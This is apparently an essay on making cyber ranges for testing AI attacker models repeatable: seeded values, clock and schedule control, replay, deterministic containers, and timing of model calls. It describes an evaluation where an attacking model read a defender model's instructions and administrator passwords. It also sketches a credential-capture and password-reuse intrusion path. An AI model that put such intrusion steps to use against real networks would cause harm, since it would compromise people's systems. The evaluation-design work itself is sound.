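A range can generate each value from a secret seed and a label, such as the name of an account. This is safer than drawing every value from one sequence, where adding an employee changes all later values. PicoCTF similarly calculated most flags from a version number and a secret, so its scoring program didn't have to look them up. The seed must be hard to guess, because if the generator is public and the seeds are the run numbers 1 to 10, anyone can calculate the passwords.

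The designer should choose the difficulty separately from the seed. *WeightBench* does this with numbered levels. In one task, the model must trace a network's logic through three layers at level 1 and nine at level 2, while the seed changes the details. For a range, the level could set the band of password positions and the number of accounts that share a password, and the seed could choose the passwords and accounts.

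Testing two models on the same sets of values may make the comparison only slightly more precise. If the values account for a share $s$ of the variance in scores and affect both models equally, this pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by $\sqrt{1-s}$. The error falls by 5% when the share is 10%, and by 29% when it is 50%. In the simulated contest that *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* audits, the randomly drawn scenario accounts for only a small share, so pairing reduces the error modestly. Pairing could help more in a range where the password's position varies widely, although matching the difficulty would remove much of that variation.

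SecGen makes all its random choices before it builds any machines and saves them to files, which a tester can keep to build the same scenario again. The files don't include values the operating systems generate later, such as machine identifiers and public keys, so the tester should also record those at the start of each run. Giving an operating system's random number generator a fixed seed is a bad idea because it would make session keys predictable and could create a weakness that real networks don't have.

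The record of generated values should be kept on a computer that neither the range nor the attacker's machine can reach. In one *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiment, the attacker read the defending model's instructions from a management machine that both used. The instructions contained administrator passwords for the monitoring system and every machine the defender managed. *DreamBench-SWE* doesn't store the generated strings in its run records, and it warns that its protection fails if someone accidentally puts the hidden solution files in the agent's environment. Range testers usually have to store the values because they need them to explain a refused login.

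Fixed values are still useful for debugging. If a login fails only occasionally, using the same password in every run rules out one possible cause. The tester should exclude those runs from the scores and generate new values before the next evaluation, because the old passwords are in the transcripts and may end up in a future model's training data.

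## How much the range varies when the attacker is scripted

A range still varies somewhat after designers have fixed the passwords, clocks and schedules. They can measure this variation by replacing the language model with a scripted attacker, restoring the same network many times and comparing the results. If the script makes no random choices, every difference between runs comes from the range. *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021) applies the same idea to the whole testbed by requiring all scripted activity to be deterministic.

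Many scripted attackers make random choices, so a tester has to separate their effect from the range's. One way is to run the script several times with each of several seeds, because only the range can make runs with the same seed differ. Ten seeds with three runs each would take 75 hours at two and a half hours per run. If scores are roughly normal, the true standard deviation caused by the range would probably lie between 0.77 and 1.44 times the estimate from these runs.

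### The undefended network in Crate

Nyberg and colleagues wanted to compare automatic defenders, so they didn't fix seeds in this way. Their results are still useful because one of the defenders does nothing. They ran 134 two-hour episodes on their 37 virtual machines in Crate, starting each episode from the same snapshot after the half-hour wait.

The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses its actions using machine-learning models and hand-written rules. In its guided configuration, Lore ignores machines off the fastest route to the payroll server. In its exploratory configuration, it picks targets more randomly and has more actions to choose from.

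The other three defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from the other subnets. One followed a fixed rule and acted on every alert. The remaining two were policies trained in a simulator, one of them with deliberate false and missing alerts. All the defenders were deterministic, so the same alerts always led to the same action.

The score is the sum of the defender's penalties, so a value closer to zero is better. At each time step, apparently every 30 seconds, the defender loses points for each machine Lore controls and each machine the defender has disabled. For a workstation under Lore's control, the defender loses 7 points per step, or 840 an hour. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation that Nyberg and colleagues report for each combination.

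| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,904 ± 133 | −2,883 ± 117 | −11,020 ± 826 | −10,875 ± 546 |
| Fixed rule | −4,721 ± 514 | −9,525 ± 929 | −11,586 ± 1,737 | −12,157 ± 1,467 |
| Trained | −6,307 ± 1,332 | −13,205 ± 1,569 | −12,422 ± 955 | −14,270 ± 1,181 |
| Trained with false alerts | −3,214 ± 429 | −5,812 ± 694 | −7,779 ± 5,723 | −8,597 ± 4,745 |

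With no defence and no simulated users, the standard deviation was 4.6% of the mean for the guided attacker and 7.5% for the exploratory one. These deviations equal the loss from one workstation over about ten minutes and about an hour, respectively.

These percentages include variation from Lore's choices and from slight differences between the networks, because the researchers removed some machines at random before each episode. The range's own contribution should therefore be smaller than the total, but the total is also uncertain. Each defender had roughly 30 episodes across four combinations, giving seven or eight per combination. With eight episodes, a measured 4.6% is compatible with a true value from 3% to 9%.

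A small spread in timing can cause a large spread in success. Suppose an attacker reaches its goal after 115 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes (about 5% of the mean). If every run stops at 120 minutes, the attacker fails in 20% of them. Lore needed roughly the full two hours, so a pass-or-fail score might have looked much less stable than the score Nyberg and colleagues used.

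### Simulated users and removed machines

On the undefended network, simulated users changed the mean score by only 0.7% with the guided attacker and 1.3% with the exploratory one. Nyberg and colleagues' attack model covers software flaws and guessed passwords, so Lore probably gained little from users being signed in. An attacker that waits for an administrator's login session would depend far more on simulated users.

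The presence of users worsened the three active defenders' scores against the guided attacker by 80%, 101% and 109%. Most of the loss came from false alerts, which led the defenders to disable healthy machines. The attack costs of two defenders also rose, perhaps because Lore kept working while they dealt with the false alerts.

In runs with neither an attacker nor a defender, the chance of a false alert for each possible attack step was 1.7% per time step without users and 3.3% with them. Over two hours, that is about four false alerts per attack step without users and eight with them. Background software therefore caused about half of the false alerts that a defender would see in a network with users. Many of these background events were traced to Windows Defender and the Microsoft Exchange mail server.

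Users mattered less when the attacker was exploratory, worsening the scores by 5% to 15%. In that configuration, Lore scans the workstations and tries to connect to them even when it can't take them over, so it raises many of the same alerts that users do.

Five people experienced in log analysis also defended the populated network, and they avoided false alerts better than any of the programs. Their average score was −2,956 against the guided attacker and −2,875 against the exploratory one. Against the guided attacker, doing nothing scored slightly better than the people did, because Lore took few valuable machines and every defensive action lowered the score.

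Removing machines had no significant effect on any defender's score. The researchers chose which machines to remove from three that the guided attacker ignores, including a print server and a certificate server. The result suggests that variation off the attack path may not matter much, but the experiment didn't test removing a machine that the attack needs.

### When a defender reacts

The policy trained with false alerts makes no random choices, but its scores were the most variable in the table. Against the exploratory attacker without users, they had a standard deviation of 5,723 around a mean of −7,779, or 74% of the mean's size. Without a defender, the figure for the same network was 7.5%.

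This policy disabled machines less readily, and in some episodes it let Lore into the workstation subnet. There, Lore can take many machines, and each one adds to the penalty until the episode ends. A different choice by Lore or an alert arriving one step late could decide whether that happens. The experiment can't show how often each was responsible.

A language model's actions also depend on its observations, so its scores could vary far more than those of an unopposed script in the same range. They could also vary less, because a model may detect a problem and retry where a script may fail whenever the host is slow. Runs with a scripted attacker therefore measure the range's effect on that script, and testers shouldn't subtract their variance from a model's.

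Reacting can also reduce the spread, as in the *BlueSTAR* trials, where the attacker follows a fixed list of stages with fallbacks in a set order. *BlueSTAR* ran four attacks three times each against a defender that follows fixed rules, and scored how well the defender contained the attacker from 0 to 1. For three of the attacks, the three scores differed by at most 0.008. In the fourth, the attacker logs in again with a stolen password each time the defender ends its session, and the scores were 0.366, 0.398 and 0.373.

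With no language model on either side, the remaining variation must come mostly from the range. The paper attributes it to network and scheduling timing. The defender checks for attacks in cycles, so how long each new login lasts may depend on when in the cycle it occurs. With a language model added, the defence blocked the stolen account early, and all three runs scored 0.426. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is unreliable, since the true value could easily be several times the estimate.

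### Faults that looked like results

Nyberg and colleagues also published a list of problems they encountered. The most serious was that the attacker had largely stopped attacking. For several rounds, the researchers attributed Lore's poor performance to their defenders. They noticed the fault only when they compared those defenders with the one that does nothing, which scored very well because there was so little attacking.

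From then on, they used the first slot of each day for a calibration run, in which Lore attacked without a defender. A run takes two and a half hours including settling time, so calibration uses one of at most nine slots a day. Judging by the undefended scores, a calibration run with the guided attacker deserves investigation if the defending side loses fewer than about 2,500 points, which is at least three standard deviations from the mean. A fault that starts at noon would still spoil the afternoon's runs before the next morning's check.

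Defensive commands also failed sometimes, for example because the monitoring system's event queues were full. The researchers had assumed that every command succeeded, and their scoring penalizes the defender for a disabled machine from the moment the defender sends the command. If a queue was full, the defender could be penalized for shutting down a machine that was still on and open to attack by Lore. Checking the machine afterwards would catch this, though a machine that has shut down properly can't respond to confirm it.

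Some of the worst interference came from the simulated users. In the first version, they could switch machines on, as real employees do, so they restarted machines that the defender had just shut down. The researchers removed this ability, which made the runs easier to interpret but eliminated a problem that real defenders have.

An early version of the command that isolated a machine also stopped its alerts from reaching the monitoring system. The defender saw nothing further from that machine, which could look like a successful defence. Separately, the researchers accidentally lost the whole network and had to restore it from snapshots that lacked some recent changes. They made those changes again by hand, a process that can unintentionally alter a range partway through an evaluation.

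Repeating a run doesn't reveal a fault that is the same every time. The machine where Lore started should have had monitoring software, but a mistake left it out of every episode, so the defenders could never see or remove Lore there. Alerts for connections to other subnets also never reached the defenders. Both faults would leave the standard deviation small while changing what the experiment measured.

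### The same scan on two testbeds

Restoring one network many times can't show whether another team would get the same results. *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds* (Tarman, Rollins and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this. Researchers at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories had measured how quickly an attacker finds vulnerable devices in a power company's control network and how soon an intrusion detector detects the attacker. A group at Texas A&M University then repeated the experiment on its own testbed.

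Both networks had 24 devices in eight substations and used the same versions of the scanning and detection software. Sandia ran each device as a virtual machine on one physical computer, while Texas A&M ran them as containers inside a single virtual machine. The script scanned either quickly or, to attract less attention, slowly.

The researchers could switch two sources of randomness on or off. The scan went through the devices in either a fixed or a random order, and the network either delivered every packet or dropped 10% of them at random. The researchers tested all four combinations at two scanning speeds, running each of the eight scenarios 100 times. The paper reports the four scenarios in which both sources of randomness were on or both were off.

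To compare the testbeds, Tarman and colleagues counted the devices found by each second of each run. Let $F_1(x)$ be the share of runs on one testbed that have found at most $x$ devices by a given second, and $F_2(x)$ the same share on the other. The two measures that worked best were

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|, \qquad A = \sum_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|.$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, $D$, is the largest gap between the two distributions and has a standard significance test. $A$ is the total area between them. Suppose every run on one testbed finds four devices, while on the other testbed half the runs find four and half find five. Both measures are then 0.5. If the runs that found five had found seven instead, $D$ would still be 0.5 but $A$ would rise to 1.5.

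With both sources of randomness off, the counts at every second were identical across all 100 runs on each testbed and between the two testbeds. With both on, the testbeds' average counts were similar but not identical. The testbeds agreed more closely on the fast scan than on the slow one, which Tarman and colleagues attribute to the fast scan's shorter duration giving the runs less time to diverge.

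The time of the first alert is a finer measurement. In the fast scan without randomness, alert times on the two testbeds differed by only milliseconds, but they were so tightly clustered that the significance test still rejected a common distribution (p = 0). In the slow scan with randomness, alert times differed by tens of seconds but overlapped so much that the test found no significant difference (p = 0.155). The p-value alone would therefore suggest that the testbeds agreed better in the slow scan, although their alert times were much closer in the fast one.

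Whether a range is repeatable therefore depends on how precisely outcomes need to match between runs. A few milliseconds don't affect a count of discovered devices, but they can determine whether a real server or an intruder answers a request first.

The teams reached this agreement only after much discussion. Sandia had shared its configuration files, but these left out some details, such as which devices had open ports. The early results also differed substantially, and the teams found out why only by comparing their alert logs and recorded traffic. One team restarted the detector between runs and the other left it running, so packets from one run could change the timing of alerts in the next. Once both teams restarted it, the results matched much more closely. Prinos and Brush likewise had to clear leftover cloud alerts between attacks.

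Two emulations can agree with each other and still differ from real equipment. *Validating an emulation based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed* (2023) compares Sandia's type of emulation with a testbed that includes real industrial controllers, and reports that the physical results support the emulated ones for several kinds of scan. Neither comparison involves Windows logins, simulated users or an hours-long intrusion, so exact agreement is probably harder to achieve in an enterprise range.

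### Changing only the load

A later Sandia experiment comes closest to varying a single source. Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues (2022), in *WiP*, used the same scan with a fixed order and no packet loss, and varied the load on the host by running between 1 and 50 copies at once. They collected 3,038 usable runs.

With up to 10 copies, the average alert time didn't differ significantly from that of a single copy. With 20 or more it did, and with 50 the alerts came later on average, some of them much later. Each copy has 27 virtual machines, so a host with 64 logical processor cores ran 270 machines without a detectable change in the average alert time, but not 540. Most of those machines sat idle waiting for the scan. The host would reach its limit with far fewer machines if they were busy Windows machines.

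The researchers also looked for a measurement that would identify unreliable runs. They tried the time that virtual machines spend waiting for a processor, the number of processes competing for the host, and the network's throughput. Discarding runs that crossed a threshold brought the rest closer to the single-copy results, but it also removed many good runs, whichever threshold they used.

The thresholds didn't carry over to a second experiment, which imitated malware communicating with its controller. That network had only four machines, and even many copies had no visible effect until the researchers halved the host's processing power. The best limit on competing processes was then 14, compared with 64 for the scan. A range operator would therefore have to find new limits for each network.

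Thorpe and colleagues also noticed markedly different results on physical hosts that should have had similar specifications. Running the scripted attacker on each host before an evaluation is an easy way to check for this.

### Varying one source at a time

None of these studies varies the sources one at a time while an AI model attacks an enterprise network. Nyberg and colleagues changed the users and the machines but did not control start order, packet timing or background jobs. Tarman and colleagues ran their scan with only the order random and with only the packet loss random, which would show how much each contributes, but they omitted those results to save space. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment changed only the resources available to an AI agent, but it used coding tasks. An AI agent validated RangeFactory's networks, but no single source was deliberately varied.

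The missing experiment is feasible with a scripted attacker. A tester could pin start order, clocks, addresses and names, network and load, scheduled jobs, and generated values as far as possible, then let each of the six vary in turn. With the fully pinned network as a baseline, there would be seven settings. About 14 runs per setting would usually reveal a doubling of the standard deviation (one-sided 5% test, 80% power), for a total of 98 runs and 245 hours on one copy of the range. Detecting a 20% increase would take almost 190 runs per setting.

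With an AI attacker, the tester would want to know whether freeing a source changes the success rate. Telling a 30% success rate from a 50% one takes 93 runs per setting, so seven settings take 651 runs, or 68 days on one copy. The scripted runs can shorten this by showing which sources to test first. They could still miss a source that affects only a language model, such as a machine name that makes a server look unimportant. Freeing sources one at a time would also miss combinations, such as a late domain controller that causes trouble only on a busy host.

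## Deterministic execution and virtual time

Fixing passwords, clocks and schedules one at a time always leaves something that can vary, such as when a disk responds. A tester could instead try to make the whole range repeatable at once. This is possible in principle because a processor that starts with the same memory and executes the same instructions almost always produces the same results. Most differences between runs come from outside data, the timing of interrupts, and the order in which processors use shared memory. Software that records or controls all three can reproduce a run, but so far only under conditions poorly suited to intrusion testing.

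### Recording a run and replaying it

The strictest method is to record one run and play it back. ReVirt, a 2002 system for investigating break-ins, does this for a whole virtual machine. According to *Cooperative ReVirt*, a follow-up paper, ReVirt starts from a saved state and logs all outside input and the timing of every interrupt. An administrator can then replay an attack instruction by instruction and inspect the machine's memory and disks before, during or after the attack.

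A replay must deliver each interrupt at the same instruction as in the original run, and clock time is too coarse to identify that instruction. The recorder therefore logs the position in the program and the number of branches (jumps in the code) executed so far. The branch count is needed because a loop passes the same position many times. If a packet interrupted the domain controller after branch 5,000,212, the replay runs to that branch, continues to the recorded position, and supplies the packet from the log.

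*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones et al., 2017) describes rr, which records a group of Linux programs instead of a whole machine. It logs the results of their system calls, which are requests to the operating system's core, such as to read a file or send a packet. During replay, rr skips most of these calls and copies the logged results into memory. It also runs only one thread at a time, so threads can't use shared memory in an order the log doesn't capture.

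On a laptop with four processor cores, recording made four of five workloads take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. The fifth, a software build that normally uses many cores, took 7.85 times as long. A test of Samba, a Linux file server, produced 6.85 megabytes of log per second, which would be about 49 gigabytes in a two-hour run.

These drawbacks are tolerable, but two other reasons make rr unsuitable for a range. O'Callahan and colleagues expect that the same approach would be considerably harder on Windows, where the interface between programs and the kernel is undocumented and apparently less stable. They also assume that no recorded program is malicious, whereas a range always contains at least one hostile program. To open its own files, rr leaves a gap in the sandboxes that some programs use, and a hostile program that knew about the gap could escape through it.

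Recording below the operating system avoids both problems in principle, but the tester has to record every machine in the network. If the machines replay together, the tester doesn't need to log the messages between them, because each sender produces its messages again. The tester would probably also have to limit each virtual machine to one processor, since recording the order in which several processors use the same memory is slow.

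A recording cannot be replayed with an attacker that acts differently, because the log includes the first attacker's packets. If a second attacker asks a file server for a different folder, the log has no reply to that request, and its later entries refer to branches that the server may never reach. The operators can let the range continue live from that point, but then all the variation that replay had removed returns. Bjarnason and colleagues found that agent runs usually diverge very early, so the recording is of little use for comparing attackers.

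Replay is useful for finding out why something happened. If a server refused a login at minute 52, a tester can replay the run and examine the domain controller at that moment. The tester can also replay to minute 51 and continue live ten times to see how often the refusal recurs. An ordinary snapshot allows this too, but only if somebody saved one just before the fault.

### Containers that always behave the same way

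A deterministic container forces every run to go the same way, so a run can be repeated without recording it. *Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski et al., 2020) describes one called DetTrace, in which a program's results depend only on the container's settings and initial files.

DetTrace intercepts a program's system calls. Where Linux could return any of several valid results, DetTrace always returns the same one. For example, it lists the files in a folder alphabetically and takes random numbers from a seeded generator. Separate programs can compute in parallel, but they make their system calls one at a time in a repeatable order. Threads within a program run one at a time.

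When a process reads the clock, DetTrace returns a value based on how many times that process has read it before. Timers expire immediately. An example in the DetTrace documentation shows a folder whose files are all dated 1 January 1970.

This works well for compiling software, where the time shouldn't affect the result, but it would cause serious errors in a range. A job that should wait 15 minutes could start again immediately, and a Kerberos ticket would expire after a certain number of clock readings. Two programs on one machine could also disagree about the time.

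Navarro Leija and colleagues tested DetTrace by building packages for Debian, a Linux distribution, twice under different conditions. Of the 15,761 packages that built normally, 24% came out identical both times, even after the researchers removed timestamps. With DetTrace, 12,130 of the packages built, and all of them came out identical both times. The other 23% ran out of time or needed something that DetTrace doesn't support.

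The builds took 3.49 times as long in total. The slowdown depends mostly on how often a program makes system calls, and was below 2% for a scientific program that mainly computes. Servers and login services make system calls constantly, so their slowdown would probably be closer to that of the builds.

DetTrace can't run programs that communicate over a network, because it doesn't support sockets. It is also limited to Linux on one family of processors. Its successor, Hermit, released by Meta (2022), also intercepts Linux system calls, so it can't run a Windows domain controller either.

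A deterministic hypervisor would apply the same idea below the operating system, so Windows could in principle run unchanged. Antithesis, a software-testing company, runs its customers' programs on such a hypervisor. For a range, the hypervisor would have to put every interrupt and packet in a repeatable order across dozens of machines. The tester would also need a rule for when each of the attacker's commands arrives, because the language model that chooses them runs outside the range.

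### Simulated and slowed time

The network simulator Shadow allows more interaction than DetTrace because it runs real programs over a simulated network. *Co-opting Linux Processes for High-Performance Network Simulation* (Jansen, Newsome and Wails, 2022) presents its second version. Shadow starts ordinary Linux programs, intercepts their system calls and handles them itself, so the programs use Shadow's clock and network instead of the computer's.

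The Shadow simulator keeps a list of future events for each simulated machine. If one machine sends a packet at 10.000 seconds over a link with a 50-millisecond delay, Shadow schedules the arrival for 10.050 seconds. If no link has a shorter delay, Shadow can safely run all the machines in parallel for 50 milliseconds of simulated time, because nothing one machine does in that interval can reach another before the interval ends. When a program waits for a packet or a timer, Shadow moves on to the next event.

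An overloaded host therefore makes the simulation take longer without changing its result. All random values come from one seed. Unlike a replay, the simulation can respond to a new attacker if the attacker's program runs inside it.

Scale isn't the main obstacle for a range. According to its documentation, Shadow supports hundreds of thousands of processes. Jansen and colleagues measured it running up to 43 times as fast as an earlier tool that also ran programs as ordinary processes, and they checked its accuracy on small networks and on large simulations of Tor, an anonymity network. Zhang, Chang and Li (2026), in *Nextmini*, consider conventional packet-level simulators too slow, but they study data centers with tens of thousands of machines, which are far larger than a company network with 37.

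Shadow's main limitation is that it replaces the Linux kernel with its own simplified version, which supported 164 system calls in 2022. Windows programs can't run in it, and an attacker can't exploit a flaw in the kernel that Shadow has replaced. In the paper's design, simulated time advances only while programs wait, so ten minutes of guessing passwords offline might take no simulated time at all. A simulation like this can't replace a range, but it could help find timing faults among the range's Linux services.

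Time dilation runs real operating systems but slows their clocks. With a dilation factor of 4, the hypervisor lets one second pass inside the virtual machines for every four real seconds. The host then has four times as long to do each virtual second's work. Machines that get only a quarter of the processing power they need therefore appear to run at normal speed, but a two-hour run takes eight hours of real time.

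Under time dilation, the hypervisor has to slow every time source that a machine can read, or Windows will get contradictory values. Any software that adds delay to the network links must slow down too. Even then, dilation is mainly a remedy for overload and doesn't make the range deterministic. At a dilation factor of four, a disk delay that varies by two real seconds varies by only half a second inside the machines, but two disk requests can still finish in either order.

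### While the model is thinking

None of these methods controls the language model, which usually runs on its provider's servers. The range keeps running while the model produces its next action, so a slow response changes when the attacker's next action falls within every job, lease and login session.

Suppose an administrator signs in to a workstation every 15 minutes and stays for two minutes. The testing software requests 60 actions from a model before the model reaches that workstation, and the model's commands take ten minutes in total to run. In run A, the model's responses take an average of 21.7 seconds. In run B, the actions are the same, but each response takes two thirds of a second longer, so the model reaches the workstation 40 seconds later.

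| Time | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 30:00 | The administrator signs in. | The administrator signs in. |
| 31:40 | The model reaches the workstation and finds the session. | The model is still on its way. |
| 32:00 | The administrator signs out. | The administrator signs out. |
| 32:20 | The model is already working with what it found. | The model reaches the workstation and finds nobody. |
| 45:00 | The next session begins. | The next session begins, but the model may have moved on. |

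A difference of 40 seconds is nothing unusual. If each response time varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the total for 60 responses has a standard deviation of

$$5\sqrt{60} \approx 39 \text{ seconds}.$$

Two runs with identical actions would then arrive at least 40 seconds apart almost half the time. If a job repeats every minute, this variation makes the attacker's arrival point in the job's cycle practically random, even if the designer has fixed the schedule. The variation matters for a policy refresh every 90 minutes only if the attacker arrives close to the refresh.

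Delays that affect a whole run are worse because they don't average out. If the provider's servers are 5% slower in the evening, the model reaches the workstation 65 seconds later in every evening run. A tester who runs one model during the day and another in the evening could mistake the delay for a difference in skill.

Response time also determines how many actions a model can take before the run ends. At the pace of run A, it can take 227 actions in two hours. If each response takes ten seconds longer, it can take only 172. Part of that difference is fair, since an intruder who uses a slow model also works more slowly, but delays caused by heavy load at the provider don't reflect the model's ability.

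### Pausing the range

Operators can remove the effect of response time by pausing every virtual machine while the model generates a response. In the example, only the ten minutes of commands would count toward elapsed time, so the model would reach the workstation at minute 10 in both runs. The administrator's first session starts at minute 15, so both runs would miss it unless the model waited. Pausing makes the phase consistent between runs, but the designer still has to choose a sensible phase.

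Pausing also removes time pressure, because a model can deliberate for an hour while nothing happens in the network. The attacker seems about three times as fast as it would be in reality. If the defenders' software needs five minutes to raise an alert, the attacker can take about 30 actions first, compared with nine or ten if the range kept running. Background work stops too, so a long scan makes no progress while the model plans its next move.

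Time synchronization can undo the benefit of pausing. By the end of the example, the range has been paused for more than 21 minutes. If the hypervisor sets some machines' clocks to real time but not others', the clocks differ by far more than Kerberos allows. Even without these corrections, the operators have to pause and resume all the machines together. If one machine gains 50 milliseconds on another at each pause, the difference is 3 seconds after 60 pauses. Logins would still work, but the order of events in the logs would be unreliable.

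Connections between two paused machines usually survive because neither clock advances. A connection to a system outside the range, such as a security product's cloud service, may time out. Operators should therefore pause the attacker's machine with the rest of the network. The software that calls the model should stay outside the range.

A better compromise is to make each response take a fixed amount of time in the range. The operators can pause the range during the call, then run it for 20 seconds before delivering the answer. They could also scale the time with the length of the response, at perhaps one second per 50 tokens, so that long deliberation still delays the attacker.

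A simpler version needs no pausing: the software around the model holds every response until 35 seconds after the request, so the 60 responses take 35 minutes instead of about 22. With the response times assumed above, at least one response would miss this limit in about a fifth of runs. Real response times probably include more long delays, so the tester should measure them before choosing the limit and log every response that exceeds it. I would start with this version because it does not disturb the clocks or connections.

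None of these controls fixes the number of actions the model takes. One extra command shifts the timing by about half a minute, nearly as much as the difference between runs A and B. Controlling response times removes the variation caused by the provider but not the variation caused by the model.

### Environments that control time themselves

Two papers from 2026 avoid the problem by having the environment control time from the start. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents with a classical belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which repeatedly sense their surroundings, deliberate and act. The simulator decides which agent goes next and how far the clock advances, so a run can be repeated exactly. The paper presents a prototype in which the same agent program is meant to run both in the simulator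 and in real use, and tries it on a group of simulated drones.

The simulator can treat an agent's loop of sensing, deciding and acting as a single event, so that nothing else can change between sensing and acting, or as three separate events, so that another agent may act in between. Baiardi and colleagues warn that this choice can lead to misleading results. Pausing a range during each model call resembles the single event, because the administrator can never sign out while the model is deciding what to do about the session. A real intruder does face that risk.

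Their method also requires someone to model the environment, which they consider unavoidable in any simulation. For an intrusion, that would mean modelling Windows, its login services and their flaws. An attacker could then exploit only the weaknesses the modeller had included, whereas a range with real software can also contain weaknesses that nobody planned.

Sahu and Arora (2026), in *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?*, test office assistants on simulated company records. In their example, a payment service fails at 18:42, an engineer asks the assistant for the incident's status at 19:05, and engineers resolve the incident at 20:55. The correct answer at 19:05 is that somebody has acknowledged the incident but nobody has found the cause. A test environment saved at the end of the evening would show the incident as resolved.

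Sahu and Arora's system stores the finished records and works out in advance what each one contained at every moment on the timeline. For each moment, fixed rules first delete anything dated later. A language model then rewrites the few fields that the rules can't handle, such as a description that mentions a later repair. Because the system saves the results before testing begins, no model affects the records during the test, and Sahu and Arora report that the reconstructed world is byte-identical in every run. They haven't yet settled how to check that a reconstructed past is accurate.

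This works because the timeline has a limited number of moments and the assistant's questions don't change what happened. An intruder, however, changes the network with almost every action. With only three sensible choices at each of 32 steps, there are about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ possible sequences, too many to prepare in advance, and each could unfold at different speeds. Sahu and Arora list branching worlds, in which a tester changes one decision and compares the outcomes, as future work.

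Their method could still supply the mail, tickets and documents that an intruder finds at the start of a run. These don't depend on anything the intruder does, so a designer could generate them once for a fictional start date and load the same records into every copy of the range.

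## A worked specification for one range

Replay and virtual time can't yet make a whole Windows network repeatable, so a designer still has to choose a control for each source of variation. The small range below is a hypothetical example of how to make those choices, and nobody has built or tested it.

### Six machines and one path

The network has a domain controller, a file server, a web server, two workstations and a monitoring server. The attacker starts with control of the first workstation and has two hours to read a payroll file on the file server.

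An IT assistant works at the second workstation. Every 15 minutes, a job running under the assistant's account tries to open a shared folder on a retired server. DNS has no record of that server, so an intruder listening on the same subnet can answer the name lookup falsely, capture the login data and guess the password from it.

The assistant's ordinary account can't open the payroll file, but the assistant also has an administrator account that can, and uses the same password for both. The path therefore requires capturing one login and reusing its password. The web server hosts internal pages for the simulated users and isn't on the path. The monitoring server collects logs, but nobody acts on its alerts during a run.

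### Three questions for each source

For each source of variation, the designer asks whether a step of the attack needs the event to occur, whether it needs the event's timing to be realistic, and whether it needs the event to be unpredictable to the attacker.

If no step needs an event, the designer can turn it off or fix it at any convenient value. If an event must occur but its timing doesn't matter, the designer also gives it a fixed value. If the timing must be realistic but can be predictable, as with the expiry of a ticket that includes its end time, a fixed value copied from a real network is enough. If the attacker must not be able to predict a value, it has to change between runs, so the designer seeds it. Some quantities, such as a disk's response time, have no usable setting or seed, so the designer lets them vary and logs them.

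| Source | Must it exist? | Realistic timing? | Unpredictable? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service startup | No | No | No | Fixed: every run resumes from a checked memory snapshot |
| Agreement between clocks | Yes | No | No | Fixed: every run starts at 9:00 on the same fictional date |
| Machine addresses | Yes | No | No | Fixed: reserved addresses |
| Failed lookup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seeded: phase within the 15-minute cycle |
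| Assistant's password | Yes | No | Yes | Seeded: drawn from a secret band of a word list |
| Reuse of that password | Yes | No | No | Fixed: both accounts always share it |
| Updates and virus scans | No | No | No | Fixed: off |
| Users' web browsing | No | No | No | Fixed: one timetable |
| Packet delay and disk response | Yes | No | No | Free and logged, with reserved processors and memory |

The failed lookup is the only source with three "yes" answers. Without it, the attacker has no path. If it started when the attacker arrived, there would be no wait, and if it started at the same minute in every run, anyone who had read an old transcript would know when to listen.

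How realistic each source of nondeterminism must be depends on the attack path. Packet delays don't need to be realistic here because no machine has the retired server's name, so only the attacker will answer. If the server still existed, the attacker would have to answer before it did, and the designer would need delays like those of a real office.

A model may also find a path that the designer never considered, perhaps through the web server. The "no" entries in the table are therefore provisional, and the designer should revisit them whenever a transcript shows an unexpected path.

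### How one fixed phase misleads

The main argument against fixing everything is that it turns variation into hidden bias. Suppose the designer gives the failed lookup the same phase in every run, and a model always listens for five minutes starting at about minute 20. A third of the possible phases put a lookup in that window. The model captures the login in 10 of 10 runs if the designer happened to choose one of those phases, and in 0 of 10 otherwise.

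Neither result looks suspicious. The exact 95% confidence interval is 69% to 100% for 10 of 10 and 0% to 31% for 0 of 10, so both exclude the true average of one third. A hundred runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. With ten independently sampled phases, the estimate is centred on one third, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{10}} \approx 0.15.$$

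That is still imprecise, but ten runs is a realistic sample size. The AI Security Institute reports that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

Natural variation in the model's arrival time weakens the argument only a little. If arrival times have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, results are mixed mainly when the lookup falls within 80 seconds of either edge of the window, which is true of about 36% of phases. In the other 64%, nearly all runs still succeed or nearly all fail.

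The designer can see that the phase of the lookup matters, but fixed details that look harmless can also matter. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* that changing a seemingly harmless part of an experimental setup can reverse a conclusion about whether an idea makes a computer system faster. They found this bias with every processor and compiler they tried, and none of the 133 recent papers they surveyed dealt with it adequately. One of their remedies is to randomize the setup.

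Animal researchers have measured how much this kind of standardization reduces the reliability of results. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues simulated studies using data from 50 published experiments on cooling as a treatment for stroke in rodents (*Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, 2018). When all 24 animals came from one laboratory, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect (their estimate from all 50 experiments) in only 48% of simulated studies. With the same number of animals spread over four laboratories, the figure was 87%. Adding more animals from a single laboratory narrowed the interval but made it less likely to contain the true effect.

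A snapshot is much like a laboratory in an animal study, because every run from it shares the same incidental conditions. Results differed greatly between laboratories, but nobody knows whether snapshots of one range differ as much. Splitting a very small sample across laboratories can also make a study miss more real effects. In simulated studies with 12 animals, the share missed rose from 30% with one laboratory to 36% with three.

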